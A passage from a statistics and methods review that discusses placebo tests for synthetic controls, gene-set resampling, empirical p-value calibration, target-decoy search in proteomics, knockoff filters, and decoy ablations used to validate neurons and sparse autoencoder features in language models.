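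The sales figures come from state tax records, not a sample of smokers, so they have no ordinary sampling error. The uncertainty is whether the weighted average would have kept tracking California if the law had not passed. Abadie and colleagues assessed this by running a placebo test on 38 other states. They excluded the District of Columbia and eleven states that had introduced large tobacco programmes or steep tax rises. They treated each remaining state as if it had passed the law in 1988, built a synthetic version of it from the other states, and measured the gap between the two after that year.

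The raw gaps are hard to compare because the method fits some states badly. The average squared error before 1989 was about 3 for California and 3,437 for New Hampshire. New Hampshire had the highest sales of the 38 states in every year before the law, so no average of the other states could reproduce its sales. A large gap there after 1988 could therefore come from the poor fit alone.

Abadie and colleagues handled this by excluding poorly fitted states, keeping only the 19 whose error before the law was at most twice California's. California had by far the largest fall of the 20 remaining states, which gives a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05. They also divided each state's average squared error after the law by its error before. California's ratio was about 130, and none of the 38 other states had one as large, which gives a p-value of 1/39, or 0.026.

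The two p-values show a drawback of matching. Stricter criteria make the remaining states more comparable to California, but they also raise the lowest p-value the test can produce. With fewer than 19 controls, even a target that ranks first cannot reach the 5% level. The p-value also depends only on California's rank, not on how far its ratio exceeds the others. A ratio of 130 gives the same p-value as one just above the runner-up's, so the p-value leaves out part of the evidence for the law's effect.

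### California was not chosen by lot

The probability of 1/39 is exact if each of the 39 states was equally likely to pass the law. Abadie and colleagues call random assignment "a rather restrictive condition" and do not claim that it holds. In their more general reading, the comparison is informative as long as California's estimate would not be expected to stand out from the others if the law had no effect. This assumption is close to exchangeability, and there is reason to doubt it. Voters may have passed the law because California was already turning against smoking, and that change in attitudes could have reduced sales even if the law had not passed.

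Hahn and Shi (2017), in *Synthetic Control and Inference*, make a more technical objection. They treat the sales figures as random draws that would come out differently if history ran again. The placebo test then needs a symmetry condition: without an effect, the gap must have the same distribution for every state. Synthetic controls tend to violate this because each state has its own weights. If the yearly shocks to states are independent with variance σ², and the weights are *w<sub>j</sub>*, the gap has variance

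σ² × (1 + Σ *w<sub>j</sub>*²).

With California's weights, this variance is 1.24σ². If a state's synthetic version consisted of a single neighbour, the variance of its gap would be 2σ², so large gaps would occur more often by chance. Dividing each gap by its standard deviation equalises the variances, but Hahn and Shi show that, when the shocks have a finite variance, the distributions have the same shape in general only if the shocks are normally distributed. In their simulations, the test's false positive rate departed from its nominal level, most clearly when a nationwide shock affected the treated state differently from its synthetic version.

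Hahn and Shi also report two replies. Abadie pointed out that the placebo test often assumes random assignment, and the symmetry follows from that assumption because the sales figures are fixed and only the location of the law is random. A referee added that the largest distortions appeared in simulations where no synthetic control could track the treated state, so a careful researcher would not have used the method there.

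Both replies are fair, but Abadie's brings back the original problem. The test would be exact if the treated state had been chosen at random, but it was not. The test therefore relies on a symmetry between states that may hold approximately but that nobody has established.

Researchers can at least calculate how much a departure from random assignment matters. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) extends the placebo test to unequal probabilities of assignment and includes a sensitivity analysis. A simple version can be done by hand. If California was *m* times as likely to adopt the law as each of the other 38 states, the p-value for its first-place rank is *m*/(*m* + 38), which is 0.05 at *m* = 2 and 0.12 at *m* = 5. The result is significant at the 5% level only if California was at most twice as likely as any other state to pass such a law. That is a demanding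 assumption, given how far California's smoking habits had already diverged.

Another approach compares California with its own past. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2018), in *Conformal Inference for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls*, propose a test that is exactly valid if the yearly errors of the synthetic control are exchangeable over time, and approximately valid under weaker conditions. The test assumes that the years after 1988 would have resembled the years before without the law, regardless of why California adopted it and Utah did not. A shift in public attitudes around the time of the vote would violate that assumption too.

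These objections weaken the p-value much more than the estimate. The synthetic version matched California for 19 years and then diverged by a quarter. A rival explanation would have to account for the timing and size of that change. California's ranking first of 39 adds only moderately to the case.

### Resampling patients or resampling genes

Geneticists often compare a group of genes with all the others in a fixed list. A microarray measures the expression of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, or roughly how active each gene is. Researchers might compare ten patients with ten healthy people and find several hundred genes whose expression differs. They then want to know whether genes from a particular set, such as those involved in DNA repair, are unusually common among those several hundred.

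*Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets* (Goeman and Bühlmann, 2007) shows that researchers calculate p-values for this question in two incompatible ways, depending on what they imagine would change if they repeated the experiment.

In subject resampling, a repetition of the experiment would measure the same genes in new people. The researcher shuffles the labels "patient" and "healthy" among the 20 people, recalculates the result for the gene set, and repeats the process many times. A small p-value is evidence that the difference would appear in other people.

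In gene resampling, a repetition of the experiment would use new genes from the same people. The researcher in effect draws random sets of the same size from all the genes on the array and checks how often they contain at least as many differing genes as the set being tested. A small p-value is evidence about other genes in the same 20 people. Goeman and Bühlmann criticise one such method because its developers claimed that it could give statistically meaningful results without any experimental replication. A comparison of only two people could then be "significant" without providing any evidence about other people.

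Common versions of gene resampling also treat genes as independent, although the expression of genes with related functions tends to rise and fall together. In the extreme case where all 100 genes in a set have identical expression, and each has a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, all 100 will show one together in 5% of experiments. A test that assumes independence would then give a p-value near zero, because 100 independent genes would almost never all show a difference by luck.

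Weaker correlations have the same effect to a lesser degree. If each of *m* genes has a probability *q* of a false positive, and the false positives have a correlation of *r* with each other, the variance of their number is

*m* × *q* × (1 − *q*) × [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*].

For 100 genes with *q* = 0.05, the expected number of false positives is 5. If the genes are independent, the standard deviation is 2.2, so 12 false positives would be very surprising. With a pairwise correlation of *r* = 0.1, the standard deviation rises to 7.2, and 12 would be unremarkable.

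Goeman and Bühlmann measured the problem in a simulation with 20 subjects and 10,000 genes divided into 100 sets. No gene truly differed between the two groups of subjects. The table shows the share of gene sets that were still significant under the standard test.

| Correlation of expression within a set | Nominal level 0.05 | Nominal level 0.01 | Nominal level 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.0061 | 0.00058 |
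| 0.3 | 0.058 | 0.022 | 0.0070 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.078 | 0.049 |

With a correlation of 0.5, a result that should occur once in a thousand tests occurred about once in twenty. The errors are worst at the strict thresholds that researchers use when they test many gene sets.

The random sets in such a test match the set of interest in size but not in internal correlation. A random set contains mostly unrelated genes whose errors average out, so the reference distribution is too narrow for a set of genes that work together. Drawing more random sets would only give a more precise estimate of that narrow distribution.

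Goeman and Bühlmann recommend resampling subjects and testing what they call the self-contained null hypothesis, that no gene in the set differs between the groups. The competitive null hypothesis is instead that genes in the set differ no more often than other genes do. They acknowledge that so many genes differ between cancerous and normal tissue that almost any set may give a significant result under the self-contained test. The competitive question can then be more interesting, but it has no straightforwardly valid p-value. Some methods combine a competitive measure with shuffled subjects, but they guarantee the error rate only when no gene on the array differs.

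### Breast cancer signatures and random genes

In many breast cancer studies, researchers have asked only the self-contained question. They derived a signature (a list of genes whose expression reflects some biological mechanism) from cells or animals, showed that it predicted how long patients survived, and took this as evidence that the mechanism matters in human cancer.

Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested whether it is unusual for a gene expression signature to predict breast cancer outcome. They used data on 295 patients from the Netherlands Cancer Institute and began with three signatures that have no apparent connection with cancer. One reflects how laughter after a meal affects blood cells, another where skin cells are located on the body, and the third how social defeat affects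 the brains of mice. All three were significantly associated with survival.

Next they took 1,890 signatures from a public database that covers all areas of biomedicine and generated a random signature with the same number of genes for each one. At the 5% level, 67% of the database signatures and 77% of the random ones predicted survival. Even at a threshold of 0.00001, 30% of the random signatures predicted survival.

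In their main comparison, Venet and colleagues compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random signatures of the same size. They confirmed an association with survival for 42 of the 47. However, 28 of the 47 (60%) did not predict survival significantly better than random signatures, and 11 (23%) did worse than the median random signature. Random signatures with more genes were much more likely to be associated with survival. The association was significant for over 90% of those with more than 100 genes, and for all 1,000 at each of the two largest sizes, 714 and 1,345 genes. A long published signature would therefore have had an advantage over short random ones if the sizes had not been matched.

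The usual p-values were valid for testing whether a signature had any association with survival, and signatures generally did. Venet and colleagues traced most of the association to the rate at which tumour cells divide (proliferation), a well-known predictor of survival. They built an index of proliferation from genes that are active in dividing normal tissue and found that 58% of all genes on the array correlated with it. After they adjusted for the index, most of the published signatures' predictive power disappeared. To check that the adjustment itself had not damaged the data, they repeated it with the index values shuffled among patients, and the associations remained.

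Some earlier researchers had tried to rule out proliferation by deleting known cell-division genes from their signatures. Venet and colleagues showed that this does not work, because many other genes carry the same signal. Comparing a signature with random ones does not require identifying those genes, since the random signatures carry the signal too.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the three unrelated signatures predicted only modest differences in risk and were tested in a single group of patients. It also argues that a signature with a real biological basis should predict survival in a particular direction, whereas the random signatures were counted as successes in either direction. It says that requiring the right direction would halve the number of random successes, and that applying the same requirement to signatures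 with both rising and falling genes would halve it again.

The point about direction is sound but does not remove the problem, because halving 77% twice still leaves about 19%, far above 5%. The objection about a single group of patients applies to the three examples but not to the main comparison. Venet and colleagues repeated that comparison in a second group and with a second measure of outcome, and in every version at most 40% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random ones. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* later found the same pattern with 48,000 random signatures, but it used the original Dutch patients, so it is not independent confirmation. *Finding prognostic gene pairs for cancer from patient-specific gene networks* notes that Goh and Wong found similar problems in other diseases.

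Venet and colleagues resampled genes, which Goeman and Bühlmann strongly warn against, but the two positions are compatible if the random signatures serve as a measure of background. A typical random signature predicts survival in these patients, so a published signature that does no better provides no evidence that its own mechanism is special. The warning applies to the published signatures that passed the threshold for the best 5% of random signatures. Published signatures often contain genes that work together, so their results probably vary more than those of random signatures, and more than 5% of them could pass the threshold by chance. Failing the comparison also does not show that a mechanism is irrelevant to cancer, since it might affect survival by speeding up cell division.

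### Calibrating a p-value with many negative controls

Epidemiologists have developed a way to correct p-values using a set of negative controls. In *Interpreting observational studies* (2014), Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues reproduced published studies of drug side effects and applied the same designs to drugs with no known link to the side effect. About 5% of these controls should have been significant at the 5% level. In a study of liver injury that compared users of different drugs, 17 of 34 controls (50%) were significant. In a study of gastrointestinal bleeding that compared patients with and without bleeds, 33 of 46 (72%) were significant, and a design that compared patients with themselves at other times gave the same proportion.

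Their remedy, empirical calibration, assumes that each study's estimate contains a bias and that the biases of the negative controls come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The researcher estimates μ and σ from the controls while allowing for the sampling error of each one. An ordinary test divides the new estimate *y* by its standard error *s*. The calibrated test uses

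*z* = (*y* − μ) / √(σ² + *s*²).

For example, suppose a drug has an estimated log relative risk of 0.40 (a relative risk of about 1.5), with a standard error of 0.15. The ordinary test gives *z* = 0.40/0.15 = 2.67 and a p-value of about 0.008. Now suppose the negative controls have a mean bias of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The numerator becomes 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, and the denominator becomes √(0.04 + 0.0225) = 0.25. This gives *z* = 1.2 and a p-value of about 0.23, so the result is no longer significant.

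More data would not make the estimate significant, because even in an infinitely large study, where *s* is zero, *z* would be only 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. The estimated relative risk would have to exceed about 1.6 for it to become significant with enough data. In large databases, where *s* is tiny, calibration can therefore matter even when the bias is small. In *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, the typical bias was only about 6% in either direction, yet 10 of 22 negative controls were significant at a strict threshold before calibration. After calibration, none of the controls were significant, and neither were any of the eight skin diseases under study.

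Unlike the placebo ranks in the California study, which count the controls, calibration fits a curve to them. It can allow for imprecise controls and produce p-values much lower than one divided by the number of units. Those low values depend on the tails of the normal curve, about which a few dozen controls provide almost no information.

### Whether the controls resemble the question of interest

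Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, object that the bias in the main study may not come from the same distribution as the biases in the controls. This could plausibly happen with a newly marketed drug, because doctors change how they prescribe a drug and which patients receive it in the years after approval, while most control drugs have been on the market for a long time. They simulated a case in which the controls had a strong bias, with an average odds ratio of 3, while the main comparison had very little. Calibration failed in this case because it corrected for a strong bias that the main comparison did not have. They also found that calibration greatly increases the risk of missing real effects.

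Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2016), in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, reply that the simulation is unrealistic because real controls vary widely in their bias, and that a sensible researcher who saw an odds ratio of 3 for all of them would abandon the design. They also stress that the biases need only come from a common distribution, so the controls need not share the main study's particular confounders. This is looser than the older requirement of U-comparability. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* instead states the assumption as a shared causal structure, which is much closer to U-comparability.

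Schuemie and colleagues' main evidence is a leave-one-out test. They set aside one control at a time, fitted the distribution to the rest, and calibrated the p-value of the one they had set aside. About 5% of the controls were then significant, which is the expected rate, even though the controls in one example ranged from ingrown nails to obsessive-compulsive disorder. This supports exchangeability among the controls, but they acknowledge that they have no evidence that it extends to other questions. The test could not provide any, because it does not include the drug of interest and would give the same result even if that drug had a completely different bias.

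They argue that a violation would probably make the calibrated p-value too large, so researchers would err on the side of caution. This holds if the main study is less biased than the controls, as in the simulation by Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen. If doctors gave the new drug mainly to their sickest patients, the main study's bias could be larger than any control's, which would make the calibrated p-value too small.

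Schuemie and colleagues agree that calibrated results can miss real effects, but they attribute this to the biased design rather than to calibration. In a crude comparison of two painkillers, no relative risk between 0.6 and 2.1 could have reached significance after calibration, however large the study. When they matched patients on their likelihood of receiving each drug, most of the bias disappeared and calibration made little difference. The controls were useful here mainly for identifying the more trustworthy design. When a design has little bias, there is less to correct, so it also matters less whether the controls are exchangeable with the target.

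### From a position in a list to a probability

The studies of tobacco, genes and drugs all compared a target with a fixed list of units: 38 states, the genes on an array, or a few dozen drugs. Nobody picked the target at random from the list. Stating the target's position in the list still requires no statistical assumption. California had the largest ratio of the 39 states, and 11 published signatures predicted survival less well than the median random one. A researcher must assume exchangeability when treating that position as the probability of a false alarm.

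The assumption can fail. California may have become the target because of a trend that also reduced smoking, a set of related genes varies more than a random set of the same size, and a new drug may have a different average bias from old ones. Matching helps only with differences that the researcher has thought of and can measure, and each added matching criterion leaves fewer controls.

Researchers can test whether the controls are exchangeable with one another, but not whether the target is exchangeable with the controls, because a target that stands out could reflect either a real effect or an unusual bias. They therefore have to justify exchangeability from what they know about how the target and the controls arose, or build controls that are exchangeable with the target by design.

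## Decoys built to be interchangeable with the target

Some researchers in proteomics and statistics build their controls instead of using existing ones. They design each decoy to behave exactly as the real item would if it had no effect. The comparison is therefore valid only if the decoys behave as designed.

### False matches in protein identification

Proteomics is the large-scale study of proteins. To identify the proteins in a sample, researchers cut them into short chains called peptides, break the peptides into fragments and measure the fragments' masses, which form a spectrum. Software compares each spectrum with the predicted spectra of peptides in a database and reports the best match. It reports a match even when the right peptide is missing from the database or the spectrum is too noisy, so many matches are false.

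In proteomics, a target-decoy search estimates how many matches between spectra and protein sequences are false. Researchers combine the database of real sequences, called targets, with a decoy database of the same size, usually made by reversing or shuffling the real sequences. The software then picks the best match for each spectrum from the combined database. The sample contains no proteins with the decoy sequences, so every match to a decoy must be false. A match to a target, called a "target hit", may be right or wrong.

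*A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2015) sets out the method's assumption that a false match is equally likely to involve a target or a decoy. The number of decoy hits above a score threshold therefore estimates the number of false target hits above it. For example, if 1,000 target hits and 20 decoy hits score above the threshold, about 20 of the target hits should be false. The estimated false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those reported, is 20/1,000, or 2%. The actual share in any one experiment may be higher or lower, and the method doesn't identify which hits are false.

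The estimate is wrong if false matches are more likely to land on targets than on decoys, or the reverse. If they land on targets twice as often, 20 decoy hits correspond to 40 false target hits, and the true rate is 4%. This could happen if the sample contains a slightly altered form of a protein in the database, because its spectrum will look more like the real sequence than the reversed one. If false matches land on decoys twice as often, the true rate is 1%, and a researcher relying on the estimate will discard correct matches unnecessarily.

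Researchers can test the equal-chance assumption by producing false matches on purpose. *OCCAM*, a method for finding small genes in bacteria, uses decoys similarly to compare sequences. Its developers shuffled sequences from the regions between known genes, so that any match had to be false, and found that about half of the matches landed on decoys. In another check, called entrapment, researchers add real sequences from a species absent from the sample, so target hits on these sequences are known to be false. *Using the entrapment sequence method as a standard to evaluate key steps* describes earlier work that used proteins from archaea, a group of single-celled organisms. Both checks assume that false matches made on purpose resemble those that occur by accident. A shuffled sequence, for example, can't reproduce the near misses that an altered protein would cause.

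### Choosing a threshold after seeing the data

He and colleagues proved that if the researcher fixes the threshold in advance, the ratio of decoy hits to target hits does not underestimate the false discovery rate on average. In practice, researchers usually look for the lowest threshold at which the ratio is below a limit such as 1%, and this search can invalidate the guarantee.

Suppose someone loaded the wrong database, so every match is false. The best-scoring match has a 50% chance of being a target hit. If it is, the ratio at that score is 0/1, which is below 1%, so the researcher reports at least one match, and every reported match is false. The true false discovery rate is therefore at least 50%.

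The remedy is to add one to the number of decoy hits. To see why, go through the false matches from the highest score down. Each is a target or a decoy with equal probability, so the expected number of false targets before the first decoy is

0 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/8 + 3 × 1/16 + … = 1.

On average, one false target falls between each decoy and the next. The search for the lowest acceptable threshold normally stops just before a decoy, so if *b* decoys lie above the threshold, about *b* + 1 false targets should too.

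With 1,000 target hits and 20 decoy hits, the correction only raises the estimate from 2% to 2.1%. It matters much more when there are few hits. With a limit of 1%, a researcher needs at least 100 target hits to report anything, whereas a single lucky match could be enough without the correction.

The proof also requires false matches to be independent of each other. This fails if one peptide produces many similar spectra, because the software may match all of them to the same wrong sequence. He and colleagues therefore prove the result only for lists that count each peptide once. Goeman and Bühlmann's correlated genes caused the same problem.

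### Why shuffled variables make poor decoys

Statisticians use a related method to decide which of many variables are relevant to an outcome. A geneticist might measure hundreds of genetic variables in each patient to find which ones provide information about a disease. A variable is null if it provides no further information about the outcome once all the other variables are known. Null variables can be hard to recognise because they are often correlated with relevant ones.

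One way to make decoys is to randomly assign each patient's full set of measurements to a different patient. The shuffled variables have the same correlations with each other as the real ones but no relationship to the disease. But they also lose their correlations with the real variables, so a null variable that is correlated with an important one may look useful in a statistical model, while its shuffled decoy will not.

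Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, measured how much this matters. They simulated 300 observations of 100 variables, with a correlation of 0.3 between each pair, and let 30 of them affect the outcome. They aimed for a false discovery rate of at most 20%. Across 1,000 trials, the rate was 45.6% with shuffled decoys and 12.3% with their own decoys, called knockoffs.

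### The two conditions for a knockoff

Let *X*₁, …, *X<sub>p</sub>* be the real variables, *K*₁, …, *K<sub>p</sub>* their knockoffs and *Y* the outcome. In the general version of the method, from Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, knockoffs must satisfy two conditions:

1. **Swap condition.** If the researcher takes any set of real variables and swaps each one with its own knockoff, the joint distribution of all 2*p* variables stays the same.
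2. **No extra information.** Once the real variables are known, the knockoffs provide no further information about *Y*.

Researchers can meet the condition about information by generating the knockoffs without looking at the outcome, but the swap condition is much harder to meet. With two variables, it requires (*X*₁, *X*₂, *K*₁, *K*₂) to have the same distribution as (*K*₁, *X*₂, *X*₁, *K*₂), among other swaps. *K*₁ must therefore be as strongly correlated with *X*₂ as *X*₁ is, a requirement that shuffled variables fail.

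An exact copy of each variable would meet both conditions but would be useless, because nothing could distinguish the variable from its knockoff. Researchers therefore try to make each knockoff as different from its original as the swap condition allows. Strong correlations between the real variables limit how different the knockoffs can be. In one standard construction for two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.8, each variable has a correlation of 0.6 with its own knockoff. If the correlation between the two variables rises to 0.95, the correlation with the knockoff rises to 0.9, and the method will miss more real effects.

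### A fair coin for each null variable

The researcher fits a single model that predicts *Y* from all 2*p* variables and compares each variable with its knockoff. One possible statistic is

*W<sub>j</sub>* = |coefficient of *X<sub>j</sub>*| − |coefficient of *K<sub>j</sub>*|.

A large positive *W<sub>j</sub>* is evidence that *X<sub>j</sub>* is relevant to the outcome. Other measures of importance also work, as long as swapping *X<sub>j</sub>* with *K<sub>j</sub>* reverses the sign of *W<sub>j</sub>* and leaves the other statistics unchanged.

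If *X<sub>j</sub>* is null, *W<sub>j</sub>* is equally likely to be positive or negative. The argument has four steps:

1. Swap *X<sub>j</sub>* with *K<sub>j</sub>* throughout the dataset. By the swap condition, the joint distribution of the 2*p* variables does not change.
2. The relationship with *Y* does not change either. Neither *X<sub>j</sub>* nor *K<sub>j</sub>* provides any information about *Y* beyond what the other real variables provide, and those have stayed in place.
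3. The swapped dataset therefore has the same probability distribution as the original, but *W<sub>j</sub>* has the opposite sign.
4. It follows that *W<sub>j</sub>* is as likely to equal any value *a* as −*a*. The same argument works for any set of null variables swapped together, so their signs behave like independent tosses of a fair coin.

The number of null variables with *W<sub>j</sub>* ≥ *t* should therefore be about the same as the number with *W<sub>j</sub>* ≤ −*t*. The researcher doesn't know which variables are null but can count all the variables at or below −*t*, which include the null ones. Let *q* be the highest acceptable false discovery rate. The researcher chooses the smallest *t* for which

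(1 + number of variables with *W<sub>j</sub>* ≤ −*t*) / (number of variables with *W<sub>j</sub>* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

and selects every variable with *W<sub>j</sub>* ≥ *t*. For example, if 30 variables are at or above *t* and 2 are at or below −*t*, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 2)/30 = 0.10. With *q* = 0.10, the researcher can select all 30 and should expect about three of them to be false.

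Barber and Candès proved that this rule keeps the false discovery rate at or below *q*, however many variables are null. Adding one serves the same purpose as in the target-decoy search. It also requires the researcher to select either no variables or at least ten when *q* = 0.10.

### What has to be random

The proof holds regardless of how the variables came to be in the dataset, even if the researcher chose them because they looked suspicious or they are the only variables of their kind. Each variable is compared with its own knockoff, so *X*₁ doesn't have to resemble *X*₂. In the California study, by contrast, the p-value depended on whether California was comparable with 38 other states.

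In Barber and Candès's original proof, the probabilities come from the noise in the outcome, and the values of the variables are fixed. This version requires a linear model with normally distributed noise and at least as many observations as variables. Candès and colleagues removed these restrictions by treating the variables' values as random. The outcome can then depend on the variables in any way, but the observations (here, patients) must be independent draws from the same distribution, and the researcher must know the joint distribution of the variables. Neither version requires the variables themselves to be randomly sampled.

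If the researcher has the wrong joint distribution, the knockoffs will violate the swap condition, and the signs of the null variables may no longer behave like fair coin flips. Candès and colleagues argue that researchers often know more about the variables than about how the outcome depends on them. For example, geneticists control the distribution in breeding experiments and can sometimes estimate it from large datasets that need not record the disease. They also report preliminary evidence that the method still works with an estimated distribution. In data on Crohn's disease, the method found twice as many genetic associations as the original analysis, though that alone does not show that the additional ones are real.

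A researcher could apply the method inside a neural network by treating the components' activations as the variables and the input texts as the observations. Only the texts would have to be a random sample. The researcher can run the network on as much unlabelled text as needed to estimate the activations' joint distribution. However, activations can have complicated distributions, and a knockoff has to reproduce all the relationships between them, not just each activation's average and spread.

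### Knockoffs for filters in image networks

Much of the work combining knockoffs with neural networks uses knockoffs of the network's inputs. In *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, for example, Liao, Shi and Xie (2026) feed real variables and their knockoffs into a network together and describe the knockoffs as negative controls. Their method selects relevant input variables and also removes unimportant weights inside the network, but it doesn't create knockoffs for the weights.

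Tang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *SCOP*, used knockoffs to decide which filters to remove from image-recognition networks. A filter is a component that looks for a particular pattern across an image. They trained a generative model to produce knockoff images, which resemble real photographs but lack the object to be recognised, and ran both kinds of image through the network. At each filter, they mixed the two outputs:

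*β* × (output on the real image) + (1 − *β*) × (output on the knockoff image).

They then adjusted *β* for every filter to maximize the network's accuracy, while keeping the network's weights fixed. A low *β* means the filter's real output was little more useful than its knockoff output, so they removed the filters with the lowest *β* and retrained the remaining network.

Tang and colleagues also tried the procedure with other kinds of control. The table shows the results for ResNet-56, a network that had an error rate of 6.30% before they removed any filters. All four versions reduced the network's computation by 56%.

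| Control | Error after removing filters |
|---|---|
| None | 6.83% |
| Random noise | 6.81% |
| Randomly chosen real images | 6.77% |
| Knockoff images | 6.36% |

Random noise violates the swap condition, and other real images contain information about the labels. Neither worked much better than no control, which suggests that both conditions matter. The evidence is modest, since the gap between knockoffs and no control is 47 of the 10,000 test images.

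The experiment also lacks the knockoff filter's statistical guarantee. The swap condition covers the entire distribution, but Tang and colleagues show that only the means and correlations of the knockoff outputs keep the required symmetry through the network's linear layers. They also removed a fixed proportion of filters instead of using the threshold rule, so they have no estimate of how many of their decisions were wrong.

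### Knockoffs for sparse autoencoder features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the full procedure to learned features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 4,096 examples. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 features in one layer, generated a knockoff for each, and fitted a model that predicted the label from all 1,024 variables. With *q* = 0.10, the threshold rule selected 129 features. At most 11 features can therefore have had negative statistics at least as large in magnitude as the threshold, since (1 + 11)/129 is about 0.09 and a twelfth would have raised the ratio above 0.10.

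Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry task-relevant information and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The data support a weaker conclusion, because a feature may also miss the threshold if its effect is small or its knockoff is too similar to it. Enkhbayar also interprets features with strongly negative statistics as misleading, but null features should have negative statistics half the time. The selected features' much larger average statistic is not independent confirmation either, because the procedure selects for large statistics.

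The false discovery rate is also in doubt because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution. One of the highest-ranked features was nonzero on only 5.2% of the reviews, whereas a normally distributed knockoff would be nonzero on almost all of them. Such a knockoff can match the feature's correlations, but the two are easy to tell apart, so the swap condition fails. It is unclear how much this changes the false discovery rate. Enkhbayar could have estimated the rate by inventing labels that depend on a known set of features and counting how many other features the procedure selected. The study also used a single random seed, and the procedure might select different features with a new draw of knockoffs.

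Even with perfect knockoffs, the test would miss features that duplicate each other. If two features always have the same value, neither adds information once the other is known, so both count as null even if the network relies on them. Similarly, some heads in GPT-2 small can take over from each other after an ablation.

The test also measures a feature's association with the label, not its effect on the model's output. A feature may carry information about a review's sentiment that later layers never use. Enkhbayar acknowledges this and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions on the features.

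## Other components as decoys

Researchers who ablate part of a network usually use other components of the same network as decoys, and rarely build knockoffs. They ablate the decoys in the same way as the target and check whether ablating the target has a larger effect. These ablations use the same code, replacement value and test inputs, so they share many side effects. Which side effects they share depends on how the researcher chooses the decoys.

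### What each kind of matching tests

The simplest decoy is a random set with the same number of components as the target. Researchers can also match the decoy to the target's layers, the usual activity of its components, or the norm of its ablation (the length of the vector that the ablation removes from the residual stream). Matching on one of these properties tests whether that property explains the target's effect, but leaves other explanations open.

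| Matched property | Rival explanation tested | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of components | Removing this many components anywhere does as much harm | The target may sit in more sensitive layers |
| Number in each layer | Removing this many components from these layers does as much harm | The target's components may be unusually active for their layers |
| Layer and typical activation | Silencing equally active components in these layers does as much harm | Equal activations can still add up to disturbances of different sizes |
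| Total norm removed | Any disturbance of this size at this place does as much harm | Later layers may be more sensitive to some directions than to others |

Activation and norm can come apart. A neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature with activation *a<sub>i</sub>* adds *a<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>* to the residual stream, where *d<sub>i</sub>* is a fixed vector. Setting a group of them to zero removes the sum *v* of these contributions, whose squared length is

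‖*v*‖² = Σ *a<sub>i</sub>*² ‖*d<sub>i</sub>*‖² + 2 Σ<sub>*i*<*j*</sub> *a<sub>i</sub>a<sub>j</sub>* (*d<sub>i</sub>* · *d<sub>j</sub>*).

If four components each have an activation of 1 and an output vector of length 1, and the vectors are at right angles to each other, ablating the components removes a vector of length 2. If the vectors all point the same way, it removes one of length 4. Components that work together on a task may well write in similar directions, so ablating a target can disturb the network more than ablating a decoy with the same activations. Comparing a set of related genes with a random set causes a similar problem, because only the related genes vary together.

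### Four families of decoy neurons

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) compared one target with four families of decoys. Zhou searched Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, for neurons that respond to frightening scenes. Zhou showed the model photographs labelled as fear or threat, happiness, sadness or neutral, and used four statistics of the neurons' activations to select 256 fear neurons. Setting these to zero reduced the model's accuracy on fear images by 0.129, or 9 of 70 held-out images. Its average accuracy on the other three classes hardly changed.

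Zhou then repeated the ablation with these decoys:

- **Random neurons:** 256 neurons from the same range of layers.
- **Layer-matched neurons:** random neurons with the same number in each layer as the target.
- **Activation-matched neurons:** for each target neuron, a different neuron in the same layer whose mean absolute activation was within 10% of the target's, or the nearest available one if none was that close.
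- **Shuffled-label neurons:** the neurons that the whole selection procedure picked after Zhou had randomly reassigned the emotion labels among the images.

The shuffled labels test an explanation that matching individual neurons cannot address, which is that neurons that separate two groups of images only by chance may still have larger effects than randomly chosen ones. In the first three families, the average loss was 0.003 to 0.004, and the upper end of the 95% range was between one and two images. With shuffled labels, the upper end was about 0.05, or three to four images. The search alone therefore produced sets with larger effects than random selection did, but much smaller effects than the target's.

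Shuffling the labels doesn't rule out that neurons distinguishing any real visual categories, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, matter more in the model than neurons selected on meaningless labels. A search with real but irrelevant labels would test this.

The target's effect exceeded all 20 draws in each family, which gives *p* = 1/21, or 0.048, the lowest value possible with 20 draws. Zhou also pooled the 80 draws to get *p* = 0.012, but the pooled set mixes four rival explanations, so this lower value is not stronger evidence against any one of them.

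### Matching the size of the disturbance

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used decoys matched on norm to study chain-of-thought reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who proposed the indirect-object circuit.) They ran each question twice, once with a direct answer and once after the model's own reasoning. Their target was the set of sparse autoencoder features active at the answer position in both runs. They removed these shared features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell.

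They compared this drop with the drops from removing three kinds of decoy. The first was an equal number of features active in only one of the two runs, and the second was an equal number active only in the direct run. For the third, which was norm-matched, they added features active only in the direct run, in random order, until the removed vector was about as long as the target's.

On LogiQA, a set of logical reasoning questions, removing the shared features from the model Qwen3-8B reduced the answer's probability by 0.67 on average. The three decoys reduced it by 0.16, 0.17 and 0.14. The decoys' effects are not close to zero in every model, although Wang and colleagues describe them that way. For Llama-3.1-8B on easy science questions, removing the shared features caused a drop of 0.36, and the norm-matched decoy caused a drop of 0.17, almost half as much.

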